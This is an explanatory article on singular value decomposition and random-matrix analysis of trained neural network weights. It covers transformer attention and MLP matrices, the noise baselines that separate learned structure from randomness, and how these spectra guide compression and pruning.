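# Singular Value and Spectral Analysis of Trained Weight Matrices

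## What do singular values and singular vectors say about a weight matrix?

Spectral analysis of weight matrices is a way to study a trained neural network from its parameters, without running it on any input. Nearly all of those parameters are in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one vector (a list of numbers) into another. A single entry seldom means much by itself. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the whole matrix as a list of simple operations ranked by strength. Researchers have used that list to look for concepts inside language models, follow signals from one part of a network to another, shrink models, and estimate how well training went.

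Every matrix has an SVD, even a matrix of random numbers, so a ranked list of singular values and vectors is not by itself evidence that the network learned anything. How much an analyst can conclude from the list depends on a few properties of the SVD and on which matrix they decompose.

### Read, scale, write

The SVD writes a matrix W as a sum of terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here each vᵢ is an input direction and each uᵢ an output direction, both of length 1, and each σᵢ is a positive number. When W multiplies a vector x, each term takes the dot product of x with vᵢ, which measures how much of x lies along that direction. It then multiplies the result by σᵢ and adds that much of uᵢ to the output. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions, so each term uses a separate component of x and contributes to a separate component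 of the output.

The σᵢ are the singular values, and the full list of them, from largest to smallest, is the spectrum. Textbooks call the input directions right singular vectors and the output directions left singular vectors, after their places in the formula. (Much transformer code writes vectors as rows and multiplies from the other side, which swaps left and right.)

For example, suppose W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Multiplying the transpose of W by W gives the matrix with rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). This matrix sends (1, 1) to (45, 45) and (1, −1) to (5, −5), so it only stretches those two directions, by factors of 45 and 5. They are the input directions of W, and the square roots of 45 and 5 are its singular values. Applying W to each input direction and rescaling the result to length 1 gives the output directions.

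| Term | Input direction | Singular value | Output direction | Share of squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.71, 0.71) | 6.71 | (0.32, 0.95) | 90% |
| Second | (0.71, −0.71) | 2.24 | (0.95, −0.32) | 10% |

Multiplied out, the first term is the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), the second has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and they add up to exactly W. The last column of the table uses the fact that the sum of a matrix's squared entries (its squared Frobenius norm) equals the sum of its squared singular values. For W, the squared entries add up to 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, and the squared singular values add up to 45 + 5 = 50. The first term accounts for 45 of the 50.

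The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values, so W has rank two. For trained weights this count is nearly useless, because a singular value of one millionth adds as much to it as a singular value of ten. Stable rank avoids this problem. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) defines it as the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. For W this is 50/45, or about 1.11, so W acts mostly like a matrix of rank one. Stable rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it changes smoothly as the matrix changes. It also doesn't depend on overall scale, as *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) notes, so doubling every weight doesn't change it.

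Stable rank can be low even when many small singular values together make up much of the squared norm. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1 has a stable rank of 1.99, although the ninety-nine smaller values account for about half of its squared norm. Some authors call stable rank "effective rank," while others use that phrase for the number of terms needed to reach a set share of the squared norm, such as 95%. By the second definition, the small matrix W has an effective rank of 2.

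### The best approximation, and the inputs it ignores

Keeping the k largest terms of the SVD and dropping the rest gives the closest rank-k matrix to W. This is the Eckart–Young theorem, and it holds whether closeness is measured by the Frobenius norm of the difference or by its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. *Six and a half intuitions for SVD*, a primer for people who study transformers, gives a short proof. For the spectral norm, it goes roughly as follows. The output of any rank-k matrix B depends on only k input directions, so B must send some nonzero combination of the top k + 1 input directions of W to zero. On that input, W − B has the same output as W, which is at least σₖ₊₁ times as long as the input. The spectral norm of W − B is therefore at least σₖ₊₁. The error of the truncated SVD is never more than σₖ₊₁, so no rank-k matrix is closer to W.

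"Best" here means closest to W as a grid of numbers. The theorem doesn't take into account the inputs that the layer receives, which amounts to assuming that they spread evenly in all directions. Suppose instead that the layer before W only produces multiples of (1, −1). W turns (1, −1) into (3, −1), but the best rank-one approximation, which holds 90% of the squared norm, turns it into zero. The same problem occurs with less extreme inputs. When they are typically more than three times as large along the second input direction as along the first, the second term contributes more to the output, because the first singular value, 6.71, is three times the second, 2.24.

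Sample inputs make it possible to find the low-rank approximation of W that best preserves its outputs on those inputs. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the inputs, and let S be an invertible matrix with SSᵀ = XXᵀ. *Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any replacement W′, the output error WX − W′X has the same Frobenius norm as (W − W′)S. The best approximation therefore comes from truncating the SVD of WS and multiplying the result on the right by S⁻¹. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced this step to language-model compression, calling it whitening, after observing that dropping smaller singular values of W could cause more error than dropping larger ones.

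Abbasi and colleagues report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for the open language model Vicuna-7B after compression by 20%. Perplexity rises from 6.78 in the original model to 8.41 with whitened truncation and to 18,644 with plain truncation, a level at which the model is unusable. However, this compression removes most of the terms. Storing a term takes a whole input direction and a whole output direction, so shrinking a square matrix by 20% means removing 60% of its terms. The result shows that plain truncation works very badly when that many terms are removed, but it is little evidence about removing only the smallest few singular values.

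In another experiment on LLaMA-7B, they applied whitening and then removed 40% of the target weights by repeatedly dropping the smallest remaining singular value anywhere in the model. Perplexity rose from 5.68 to 32,750. When they instead chose terms by their estimated effect on the model's loss, aiming to keep the running total of those effects near zero, perplexity was 11.4. The sizes of singular values in different matrices are therefore not directly comparable. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) also points out a limitation of S, which is that practitioners estimate it from a fixed calibration sample and then use one truncation for every input.

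The spectrum of the weights is different from the spectrum of the activations, the vectors that flow through the network when it runs. The SVD of a matrix of activations, which is essentially what principal component analysis computes, describes the data and the network together. In the example above, W has full rank, but if all its inputs lie along (1, −1), its outputs lie along a single line. Real transformers show a milder version of this. *Lillama* (2024), a compression study, found that the activations of transformer layers are closer to low rank than the weights, which agrees with earlier work by Yu and Wu that *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) also summarizes. *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025) adds that pretrained weights may not be low-rank at all in some layers. Anyone who claims that a network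 "is low-rank" therefore needs to say which spectrum they computed.

### The matrices of a transformer

Most of the work in this field concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector through one matrix and adds its result back through another. Attention heads move information between tokens' vectors, and feed-forward layers, usually called MLPs, process each token separately. The unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

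An attention head has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that these are easier to think about as two products. The QK matrix, the product of the query and key weights, determines where the head attends. The OV matrix, the product of the value and output weights, determines what the head writes when it attends there. The table gives typical sizes for a small model with 768 dimensions in its residual stream and 64 in each head.

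| Matrix | Rows × columns | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| QK, one head | 768 × 768 | 64 |
| OV, one head | 768 × 768 | 64 |
| MLP input | 3,072 × 768 | 768 |
| MLP output | 768 × 3,072 | 768 |
| Unembedding | about 50,000 × 768 | 768 |

The low ranks in the first two rows come from the architecture. The value weights map 768 numbers to 64 and the output weights map those 64 back to 768, so an OV matrix has rank at most 64. At least 704 of its 768 singular values are therefore zero before training and stay zero throughout it. A sharp drop in the spectrum after the 64th singular value is a result of the chosen head size, not of anything the model learned.

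It also makes sense to decompose the product rather than its factors, because the factors can change without affecting the head's behavior. Multiplying the value weights by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and the output weights by its inverse can change the singular values of both factors, but it leaves the OV matrix and its singular values the same. The residual stream allows a similar change because it has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate it, together with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. The individual weights would look completely different afterward, but all singular values would stay the same, which is an advantage of studying singular values over individual weights.

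An MLP's input and output matrices cannot be multiplied together in the same way, because a nonlinear function between them acts on each of the 3,072 neurons separately. Analysts therefore decompose each matrix on its own. A singular term is somewhat like a neuron, since it reads along one direction and writes along another, but it has no nonlinearity of its own. On the side that faces the neurons, a singular vector is a blend of many neurons, and the network processes that blend one neuron at a time.

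Two papers that report "the spectrum" of the same head may have decomposed slightly different matrices, because they handled layer normalization or biases differently. Layer normalization rescales the residual stream before each read, and folding its learned scale factors into the next matrix changes that matrix's singular values. Biases, the constants that a layer adds, can be included too. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) appends a constant 1 to every input and puts the biases in an extra row of each matrix, so that one SVD covers both weights and biases.

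### Where the decomposition is not unique

A matrix has unique singular values, but its singular vectors are not quite unique. They can vary in two ways, and both make individual vectors harder to interpret.

Flipping the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves their term in the decomposition unchanged, so the software's choice between the two versions is arbitrary. If an analyst finds that an output direction raises the scores of words about fire and lowers those of words about ice, then "the fire direction" and "the ice direction" are equally good names for it. Flipping only one of the two vectors would change the matrix, so the analyst can still say which end of the input direction leads to which end of the output direction.

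The other ambiguity is more serious and arises when two singular values are equal or nearly equal. If they are equal, rotating the two input directions within their plane and the two output directions by the same angle leaves the sum of the two terms unchanged. If they are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can turn the singular vectors a lot. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has singular vectors along the axes. Adding 0.01 to each of the two zeros turns the vectors by about 32 degrees but barely changes the singular values. The same addition to a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) turns the vectors by about 0.3 degrees. A small amount of training noise could therefore thoroughly mix two vectors with similar singular values, while preserving the plane they span. When several singular values are close together, the subspace spanned by their vectors can be trusted,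 but an interpretation of one vector in it needs further support, for instance from a second training run.

### Singular values are not eigenvalues

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* explains that rectangular matrices have no eigenvectors because they turn a vector with n entries into one with m entries, so the output cannot be a multiple of the input. An MLP input matrix is rectangular, so it has singular values but no eigenvalues.

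A square matrix has both eigenvalues and singular values, and they usually differ. The matrix W from the worked example has eigenvalues 3 and 5 but singular values 6.71 and 2.24. Its eigenvectors, (1, −2) and (0, 1), are not at right angles, unlike its singular vectors. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts on vectors, but not whether the output resembles the input. For example, the identity matrix returns every vector unchanged, and its negative reverses every vector. Both have singular values that are all 1, although the eigenvalues are all 1 for the identity and all −1 for its negative.

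Elhage and colleagues needed this distinction to find attention heads that copy. When a copying head attends to a token, it raises the score of that same token as the next one. They multiplied together the embedding (which turns tokens into vectors), the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The product is a square matrix, with a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens, that shows how attending to any token changes the score of every token. A positive eigenvalue means that some set of tokens, taken together, raises its own scores. Random matrices of this kind have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. In a one-layer model without MLPs, 10 of the 12 heads had predominantly positive eigenvalues, and reading through the largest matrix entries by hand supported the conclusion that these heads copy. The test has since become a common first step in searching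 for copying heads. *An induction head in disguise* used it to look for one in a small model that predicts text character by character.

Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof, as Elhage and colleagues say. They show copying on average over tokens, but because eigenvectors need not be orthogonal, a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of a token it receives. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the −1 in its top-left corner means that the first token lowers its own score.

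An error in the same paper came from treating singular values like eigenvalues. The products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can quickly get those of a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix from a 64 × 64 one. This shortcut doesn't work for singular values, but the team's software applied it to a Frobenius norm, which depends on them, when measuring how strongly heads in one layer feed heads in the next. As a result, the diagram showed fewer connections than the model had, and the team later published a corrected one.

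### Features and two ways of reading an SVD

Researchers often hope that singular vectors will turn out to be features, which are directions in activation space that represent something, such as the plural or the topic of law. The definition of the SVD doesn't guarantee this. The singular vectors on each side of a matrix are mutually orthogonal, so there can't be more of them than dimensions. Many researchers think that networks store more features than that by using directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The simplest case is three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The residual stream creates pressure toward superposition because it has few dimensions relative to the neurons that write to it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLP layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

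Research on the SVD of trained weights falls into two largely separate traditions. One studies the singular vectors. Researchers take the strongest input and output directions of an OV or MLP matrix and translate them into words through the unembedding, or remove them one at a time to see what the model loses. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, treat each singular component of an attention head as possibly having a separate function. The other tradition ignores the vectors and studies the distribution of the singular values. Researchers compare the spectrum with the one the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts for a random matrix, or fit a power law to the largest values and use its exponent to estimate how well the network learned. Both approaches need a baseline, because a random matrix also has a largest singular value and corresponding singular vectors.

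## How can learned structure be told from random noise?

Each weight matrix starts with random numbers, so its initial spectrum contains no learned structure. Training then changes the weights, but in wide networks it may change them only a little. Random matrix theory precisely predicts the singular values and vectors of large random matrices, which gives a baseline for identifying what training added.

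### The spectrum of pure noise

Take a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n is at least as large as m, and fill it with independent random numbers that have mean zero and variance σ²/n. The number σ is the noise scale, and q = m/n describes the matrix's shape. The Marchenko–Pastur law states that as n and m grow with q fixed, the singular values fill the range from a = σ(1 − √q) to b = σ(1 + √q), with density

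g(x) = √((x² − a²)(b² − x²)) / (πqσ²x)

Outside this range the density is zero. The values inside it form the bulk, and b is its upper edge.

For example, a matrix with 1,000 rows, 500 columns and a noise scale of 1 has q = 0.5, so its bulk runs from 0.293 to 1.707. The largest singular value of pure noise is therefore almost six times the smallest, although no direction in the matrix is special. For a square matrix, the bulk runs from 0 to 2. Noise alone produces a steadily declining spectrum, so such a spectrum is not evidence of learning.

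*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) states the law for any independent, identically distributed entries with a finite fourth moment, a condition that rules out very frequent extreme values. The entries don't have to follow a bell curve. Independence matters more in practice, because OV and QK matrices are products. Their entries depend on one another even before training, so the law doesn't describe their nonzero singular values. A fair baseline for an OV matrix is the product of two random matrices with the same sizes as its factors.

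The edge is exact only in the limit of infinite size. In a finite matrix, the largest singular value varies from one random draw to the next, and its square follows the Tracy–Widom distribution after suitable rescaling. A value slightly above the edge can thus still be noise. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, use a cutoff that allows for this. Its square is

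σ²[(1 + √q)² + t · n^(−2/3) · q^(−1/6) · (1 + √q)^(4/3)]

where t is a percentile of the Tracy–Widom distribution. They choose the 90th percentile, which is about 0.45, so pure noise crosses the cutoff about one time in ten. For the 1,000 × 500 matrix, this moves the cutoff only from 1.707 to 1.710. However, someone who applied it to 100 untrained matrices would find false outliers in about ten of them. The 99th percentile is safer for a model with many layers and raises the cutoff only to 1.721.

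### Signal plus noise

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, treat a trained weight matrix as a sum, W = signal + noise. The signal has low rank and holds what the network learned, while the noise has independent random entries. Singular values don't simply add when matrices do, so a signal of strength 3 (a singular value of 3 in the signal matrix) doesn't appear in W at exactly 3. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved where it does appear. With a noise scale of 1, a signal of strength θ produces a singular value at

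√((1 + θ²)(q + θ²)) / θ

as long as θ is greater than the fourth root of q. A weaker signal produces no outlier. The table applies their formulas to the case q = 0.5. Squared overlap is the squared dot product between the observed singular vector and the true one, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

| True strength | Observed singular value | Squared overlap, shorter side | Squared overlap, longer side |
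|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Below 0.841 | No outlier above 1.707 | 0 | 0 |

The shorter side of the 1,000 × 500 matrix is the input side, whose vectors have 500 entries. Nishikawa and colleagues simulated the first two rows with 100 random noise matrices at each of three sizes, the smallest 100 × 200. The average overlaps for the shorter side matched the predictions to within about 0.001, so the theory works well at sizes much smaller than a typical transformer layer.

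Noise inflates a singular value because it adds to the length of W's output. When W is applied to the true input direction of the signal with strength 3, the signal contributes an output of length 3 and the noise contributes one of length about 1, nearly at a right angle to the first. The total length is therefore about √10, or 3.16. The largest singular value is the most that W can stretch any input of length 1, so it must be at least that large. It is 3.25 because a slightly tilted input also picks up chance patterns in the noise and is stretched even more. This tilt is also why the observed singular vector differs slightly from the true one.

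In the third row of the table, a signal of strength 1 produces an outlier close to the edge, but two-thirds of the squared length of its observed input direction is noise. Anyone who translated that vector into words would mostly be interpreting randomness. In a smaller matrix, 200 × 100, the 99% Tracy–Widom cutoff is about 1.75, so the same signal would not count as an outlier.

If a signal's strength is below 0.841, the top singular vector of W is at a right angle to the signal in the limit of large matrices, so examining that vector more carefully doesn't help. A signal strong enough to detect can still be a tiny part of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm. In the 1,000 × 500 example, the noise contributes about 500 to the squared norm, and a signal of strength 3 adds only 9. A rule that keeps singular terms until they reach 90% of the squared norm would keep hundreds of noise terms.

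The formula also works in reverse. Given an observed outlier γ, and again with a noise scale of 1, let c = γ² − q − 1. The true strength is then √(c + √(c² − 4q)) / √2, which turns 3.25 back into 3. (The June 2022 version of the paper by Staats and colleagues omits the division by √2, which would give 4.24.) Staats and colleagues used the correction to repair image classifiers that they had deliberately trained on some wrong labels. Deleting the small singular values and shrinking the large ones improved accuracy on new images by up to 6%. But the repair stopped helping when they kept training long after the networks fit every training image. They interpret this as signal and noise mixing until no clear boundary remained, which is a limit of the additive model.

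### Estimating the noise scale

All of these thresholds depend on σ, which is unknown for a trained matrix. The variance of all its entries gives a rough estimate, but the signal inflates it. Both common methods instead fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to the bulk of the spectrum.

Bulk matching sorts the singular values and ignores the highest and lowest 20%. It compares each remaining value with the one the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts at the same rank for a noise scale σ of 1. If the observed values are about 0.8 times the predicted ones, then σ is about 0.8. Gaussian broadening replaces each singular value with a narrow bell curve whose width depends on the distance to neighboring values. It adds the curves into a smooth density and looks for the σ whose Marchenko–Pastur curve fits that density best.

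Nishikawa and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of image classifier, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photos in ten classes). They scored each threshold by estimating how well the singular vectors above it match those of the signal, with more weight on the strongest. The results differed most for the first layer of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, where bulk matching found 226 outliers among 1,024 singular values and broadening found 260. The scores were almost the same, 0.969 and 0.971, because the extra values lie close to the edge and carry little weight. For another network, both low-rank versions, one per threshold, were 76.3% accurate. The choice of method therefore seems to matter little for compression, though it does matter for counting what a layer learned.

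That comparison can't show whether the bulk is noise, since the score is calculated on the assumption that it is. A more direct check in the same paper gives some reason to doubt that it is. Removing the singular values inside the bulk in a network for MNIST lowered its accuracy from 98.3% to 94.2%, more than tripling its errors.

Another option is to build the baseline from the layer itself. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) compares the spectrum of a randomized version of each layer with a Marchenko–Pastur fit, and treats any large outliers that remain as a sign of overfitting. A simple way to randomize a matrix is to shuffle its entries, which keeps every weight but destroys their arrangement. An outlier that survives shuffling must come from the values of the weights, such as a few enormous ones or a nonzero average.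 For example, adding 0.01 (a third of the entries' standard deviation) to every entry of the 1,000 × 500 noise matrix creates a singular value of about 7.

### Tests on gaps and vector entries

The shape of the bulk depends on how the random entries were generated, and training can distort it. Some other properties hold for a much wider class of random matrices. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) tested several of these properties on trained image classifiers.

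One test uses the spacing between neighboring singular values. The singular values of a random matrix repel one another, so two of them are rarely very close. To measure this, researchers first "unfold" the spectrum, stretching it so that the average gap is 1 everywhere. The gaps s in a random matrix then approximately follow the Wigner surmise, with density (πs/2)·exp(−πs²/4). Under this formula, fewer than 1% of gaps are smaller than 0.1, compared with nearly 10% if the values were independent.

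Thamm and colleagues applied this test to 22 layers. Some came from networks they had trained on CIFAR-10, and others from AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, larger networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photos. For each layer they computed a p-value, the probability that random gaps would deviate from the formula at least as much as the layer's did. The p-values ranged from 0.160 to 0.993, all well above the usual rejection level of 0.05. A weak test can also produce high p-values, but they also fitted a more general formula with a parameter that is 0 for independent values and 1 for random matrices. The fitted parameters were between 0.79 and 1.04.

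They also tested longer-range order. In a stretch of the unfolded spectrum that contains ten singular values on average, the count has a variance of about 0.9 for a random matrix and 10 for independent values. The trained layers were again close to the random-matrix prediction.

These tests show that the bulk behaves like that of a random matrix, but they are poor tools for finding what a network learned. The spacings looked just as random in networks whose weights had changed a lot during training as in those whose weights had hardly changed.

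The singular vectors were more informative. In a random matrix, the m entries of a singular vector look like draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m, which physicists call the Porter–Thomas distribution. The test measures how far a vector's entries deviate from this distribution and averages the p-values of 15 neighboring vectors. Staats and colleagues refined the test to account for the slight dependence among entries that arises because a singular vector always has length 1. They simulated 50,000 random vectors of length 1 to find how much deviation to expect.

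In most layers, only the vectors of the largest singular values failed the test. In the first hidden layer of one fully connected network, the p-values dropped below the normal range for singular values above 2.3, which were 14.3% of the total. A Marchenko–Pastur fit to the same layer put the edge at about 2, so the two different methods gave nearly the same boundary. Thamm and colleagues found that the vectors of the smallest singular values also deviated in a small convolutional layer, although the statistics are less reliable with only 300 singular values. These vectors also deviated in a network whose weights they had made change more than usual.

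### Random-looking weights that still matter

Part of a matrix can pass every test for randomness and still contain something the network learned. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher" of the same design whose weights are random. A perfect student can end up with exactly the teacher's weights, so its matrices are indistinguishable from noise even though it has learned everything there is to learn. They argue that the tests work for image classification because the rule that sorts images into classes fits into a low-rank matrix, and they leave open how far this extends to other problems.

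In a less artificial case, Staats and colleagues trained a convolutional network on images with completely shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. It reached 100% training accuracy. In one layer, deleting more than the smallest 30% of singular values sharply reduced that accuracy. With correct labels, about 90% could be deleted before accuracy fell sharply. The memorized labels depended on intermediate singular values whose vectors passed the randomness test.

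The Porter–Thomas test has a further weakness for transformers. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so a random rotation of it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The entries of every singular vector on the residual-stream side therefore look normally distributed, even for the most important learned directions. Passing the test on that side is thus very weak evidence of noise, though failing it is still evidence of structure.

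Networks can also learn while their weights hardly change, which researchers call lazy training. Thamm and colleagues produced it by multiplying a network's final outputs by 5 and scaling down the loss to match, so that small weight changes were enough for it to learn. The resulting network classified 50.4% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 55.2% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. Its second hidden layer looked random in every test: the spectrum was almost unchanged from before training, and even the vectors of the largest singular values looked random. But when they reset only this layer to its initial weights, accuracy fell to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something that the tests did not detect.

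They locate the missing information in the change from the initial weights, not in the random bulk. When they subtracted the initial matrix from the trained one, the difference also had a random bulk, but the vectors of its largest singular values were clearly not random. This fits the detection threshold above, because the initial weights act as noise in the full matrix and can hide a weak signal. Subtracting them lowers the noise scale and therefore the threshold. This requires the initial weights, which people who download a finished model usually don't have.

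Removing the random bulk of a lazily trained network may stop the network from working, even if the bulk contains no information about the task. Such a network behaves almost like a linear approximation around its random initial weights, so the effect of the small learned change depends on those weights.

### How weight decay moves the baseline

Many training methods use weight decay, also called L2 regularization, which shrinks the initial noise by pulling all weights slightly toward zero at every step. For example, if each step multiplies the weights by 0.9999 and nothing replaces the lost noise, 37% of the initial noise remains after 10,000 steps. For q = 0.5, the upper edge then falls from 1.707 to 0.63, and a learned signal of strength 0.5, previously too weak to detect, produces an outlier at 0.70. An analyst who used the noise scale from before training would dismiss this outlier as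 part of the bulk.

The noise scale should therefore come from the trained matrix. For this reason, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) used each matrix's own variance when they studied transformers in *Small Singular Values Matter*. They found deviations both below the lower edge and above the upper edge.

In theory, weight decay can remove the noise. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a network with L2 regularization converges to a local minimum of its loss, the random part of a weight matrix vanishes as the matrix grows. Independent noise mostly averages out before it reaches the network's output, so removing it barely changes the predictions but lowers the regularization penalty. Without regularization, the noise can remain. The proof assumes that the noise is independent of the rest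 of the network, which seems doubtful when the other weights have adapted to it, as in lazy training.

Real networks are also some way from this limit. In a vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images), the same paper found that on average about 89% of a layer's singular values were below the fitted edge. The size of the remaining bulk depends partly on how long and how strongly weight decay acted, so it doesn't directly measure how little a layer learned.

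### Pruning with the Marchenko–Pastur edge

Berlyand and colleagues found that deleting all the singular values below the edge significantly degraded vision transformers, which suggests that not all of them are noise. They left that step out of their final method, which instead uses the Marchenko–Pastur fit to decide how many individual weights to remove from each layer, removing more from layers that look more random. The method removed 30% of a large vision transformer's parameters, and one pass through the training data restored the original accuracy of 85.85%. The paper's summary reports an accuracy loss of less than 1% for cuts of 30% to 50%, but in the 50% case it describes for this model, accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points even after further training.

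Berlyand and colleagues (2026) found large differences between layers of the same model. In one matrix of a vision transformer, 99.73% of the singular values were in the bulk and the fit was nearly perfect, while in another only 73% were in the bulk and the fit was poor. They also tested several pruning methods on the same model with the same brief retraining. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, where the full model scores 85.11%.

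| Pruning method | 20% of weights removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the smallest weights | 84.87% | 81.67% | 67.44% |
| Target the part below the edge | 84.97% | 82.57% | 71.53% |
| Over-prune, then restore useful weights | 84.76% | 83.27% | 77.94% |
| Smallest weights first, then restoration | 84.89% | 83.37% | 78.01% |

At 20%, the methods are practically tied. At 50% and 70%, using the edge directly is better than ignoring the spectrum, so the baseline carries some information about what can be removed from a network. Restoration does better still. It uses the Marchenko–Pastur fit only to set a budget for each layer, then chooses which weights to bring back. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of those budgets from that of the restoration step. Berlyand and colleagues call cutting everything below the edge too coarse for modern vision transformers,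 and they don't claim that every direction below it is noise.

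## Which transformer weight matrices are low-rank, and which stay close to random?

Calling a transformer "low-rank" may mean any of three things, each of which needs separate evidence: that its architecture limits the rank of a matrix, that a matrix's singular values fall quickly, or that its activations occupy few dimensions.

### Rank limits from the architecture

A head's QK and OV matrices have no more nonzero singular values than the head has dimensions. In a model with a 768-dimensional residual stream and 64-dimensional heads, these 64 values are similar in size before training. Each matrix starts as the product of two random factors whose singular values lie between about 0.71 and 1.29 times a common scale, so its largest singular value is at most about 3.3 times its smallest nonzero one. A steep decline among the 64 values therefore comes from training. *Singular Value Structure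 of Transformer Attention Heads* compares trained heads with random ones to estimate how many dimensions each head uses.

Other weight matrices mostly have no such limit. *SETOL* (2025), a theoretical study of trained weights, notes that non-square layers in well-trained networks generally keep full rank. For these matrices, it is more useful to check whether the spectrum falls faster than that of a random matrix of the same shape.

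### Low-rank features, full-rank weights

In *Compressing Transformers*, Yu and Wu (2023) compared weights with activations, which they call features. They ran the ImageNet validation images through DeiT-B, a 12-block vision transformer, and calculated the percentage of directions needed to capture 90% of the "energy" of the weights, inputs and outputs. The outputs needed the smallest percentage, while the weights were nearly full rank.

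They then replaced layers with pairs of thinner ones that keep only the main output directions, which they estimated from 2,000 unlabeled images. After brief further training on the same images, the model had 33% fewer parameters and lost only 0.23% accuracy.

A random 3,072 × 768 matrix, the shape of an MLP input matrix in DeiT-B, needs about 76% of its singular values to hold 90% of its squared norm, so a high percentage for trained weights doesn't show that every direction is useful. The two types of layer that Yu and Wu plotted turn 768 numbers into 2,304 or 3,072, so their outputs can vary in at most a third or a quarter of the available dimensions. Part of the gap between the percentages for weights and outputs may therefore come from the architecture.

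However, the finding has held up in language models. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that the mainstream models of its time have high-rank weights and low-rank features, as does the *Lillama* study.

Not all transformers have full-rank weights, and the rank can depend on the type of data. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) proves that inputs confined to few dimensions lead to attention matrices with good low-rank approximations. Embedded time series are confined in this way, whereas text and images have higher-rank inputs that lead to incompressible attention matrices. In the same study, compressing Chronos, a forecasting model, cut memory use by 81.4% and running time by 65.4% with no loss of accuracy.

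### Spectra by matrix type

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats and colleagues compared the weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. They decomposed the query, key, value and attention-output matrices separately, keeping all the heads of a layer together. The table shows where they found singular values outside the random range in block 10 of two of the models.

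| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Large end | Large end |
| Key and value | Large end | Both ends |
| Attention output | No clear outliers | No clear outliers |
| MLP gate | Not in this model | Both ends |
| MLP up (input) | Both ends | Both ends |
| MLP down (output) | Both ends | No small outliers |

BERT fits the same pattern, and its MLP input matrix in block 10 had outliers at both ends of the spectrum. Averaged over all blocks, the query matrices of all three models had larger outliers than the attention-output matrices. Staats and colleagues suggest this is because query weights need to capture more complex relationships between tokens.

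Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, counted outliers in 11 models and found almost as many in attention-output matrices as in query matrices. This looks quite different from earlier counts, but the 2026 paper uses a much lower threshold. It estimates the noise scale from the median squared singular value. With the usual formula for the edge, this method would flag about 31% of the singular values in a purely random square matrix.

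The table compares their results for Llama-3-8B with this baseline. It gives the share of singular values above the threshold and the share of the squared norm those values account for, with the figures for a random matrix of the same shape in parentheses.

| Matrix | Singular values above threshold | Share of squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 37% (31%) | 90% (72%) |
| Key | 33% (13%) | 75% (25%) |
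| Value | 21% (13%) | 43% (25%) |
| Attention output | 36% (31%) | 86% (72%) |

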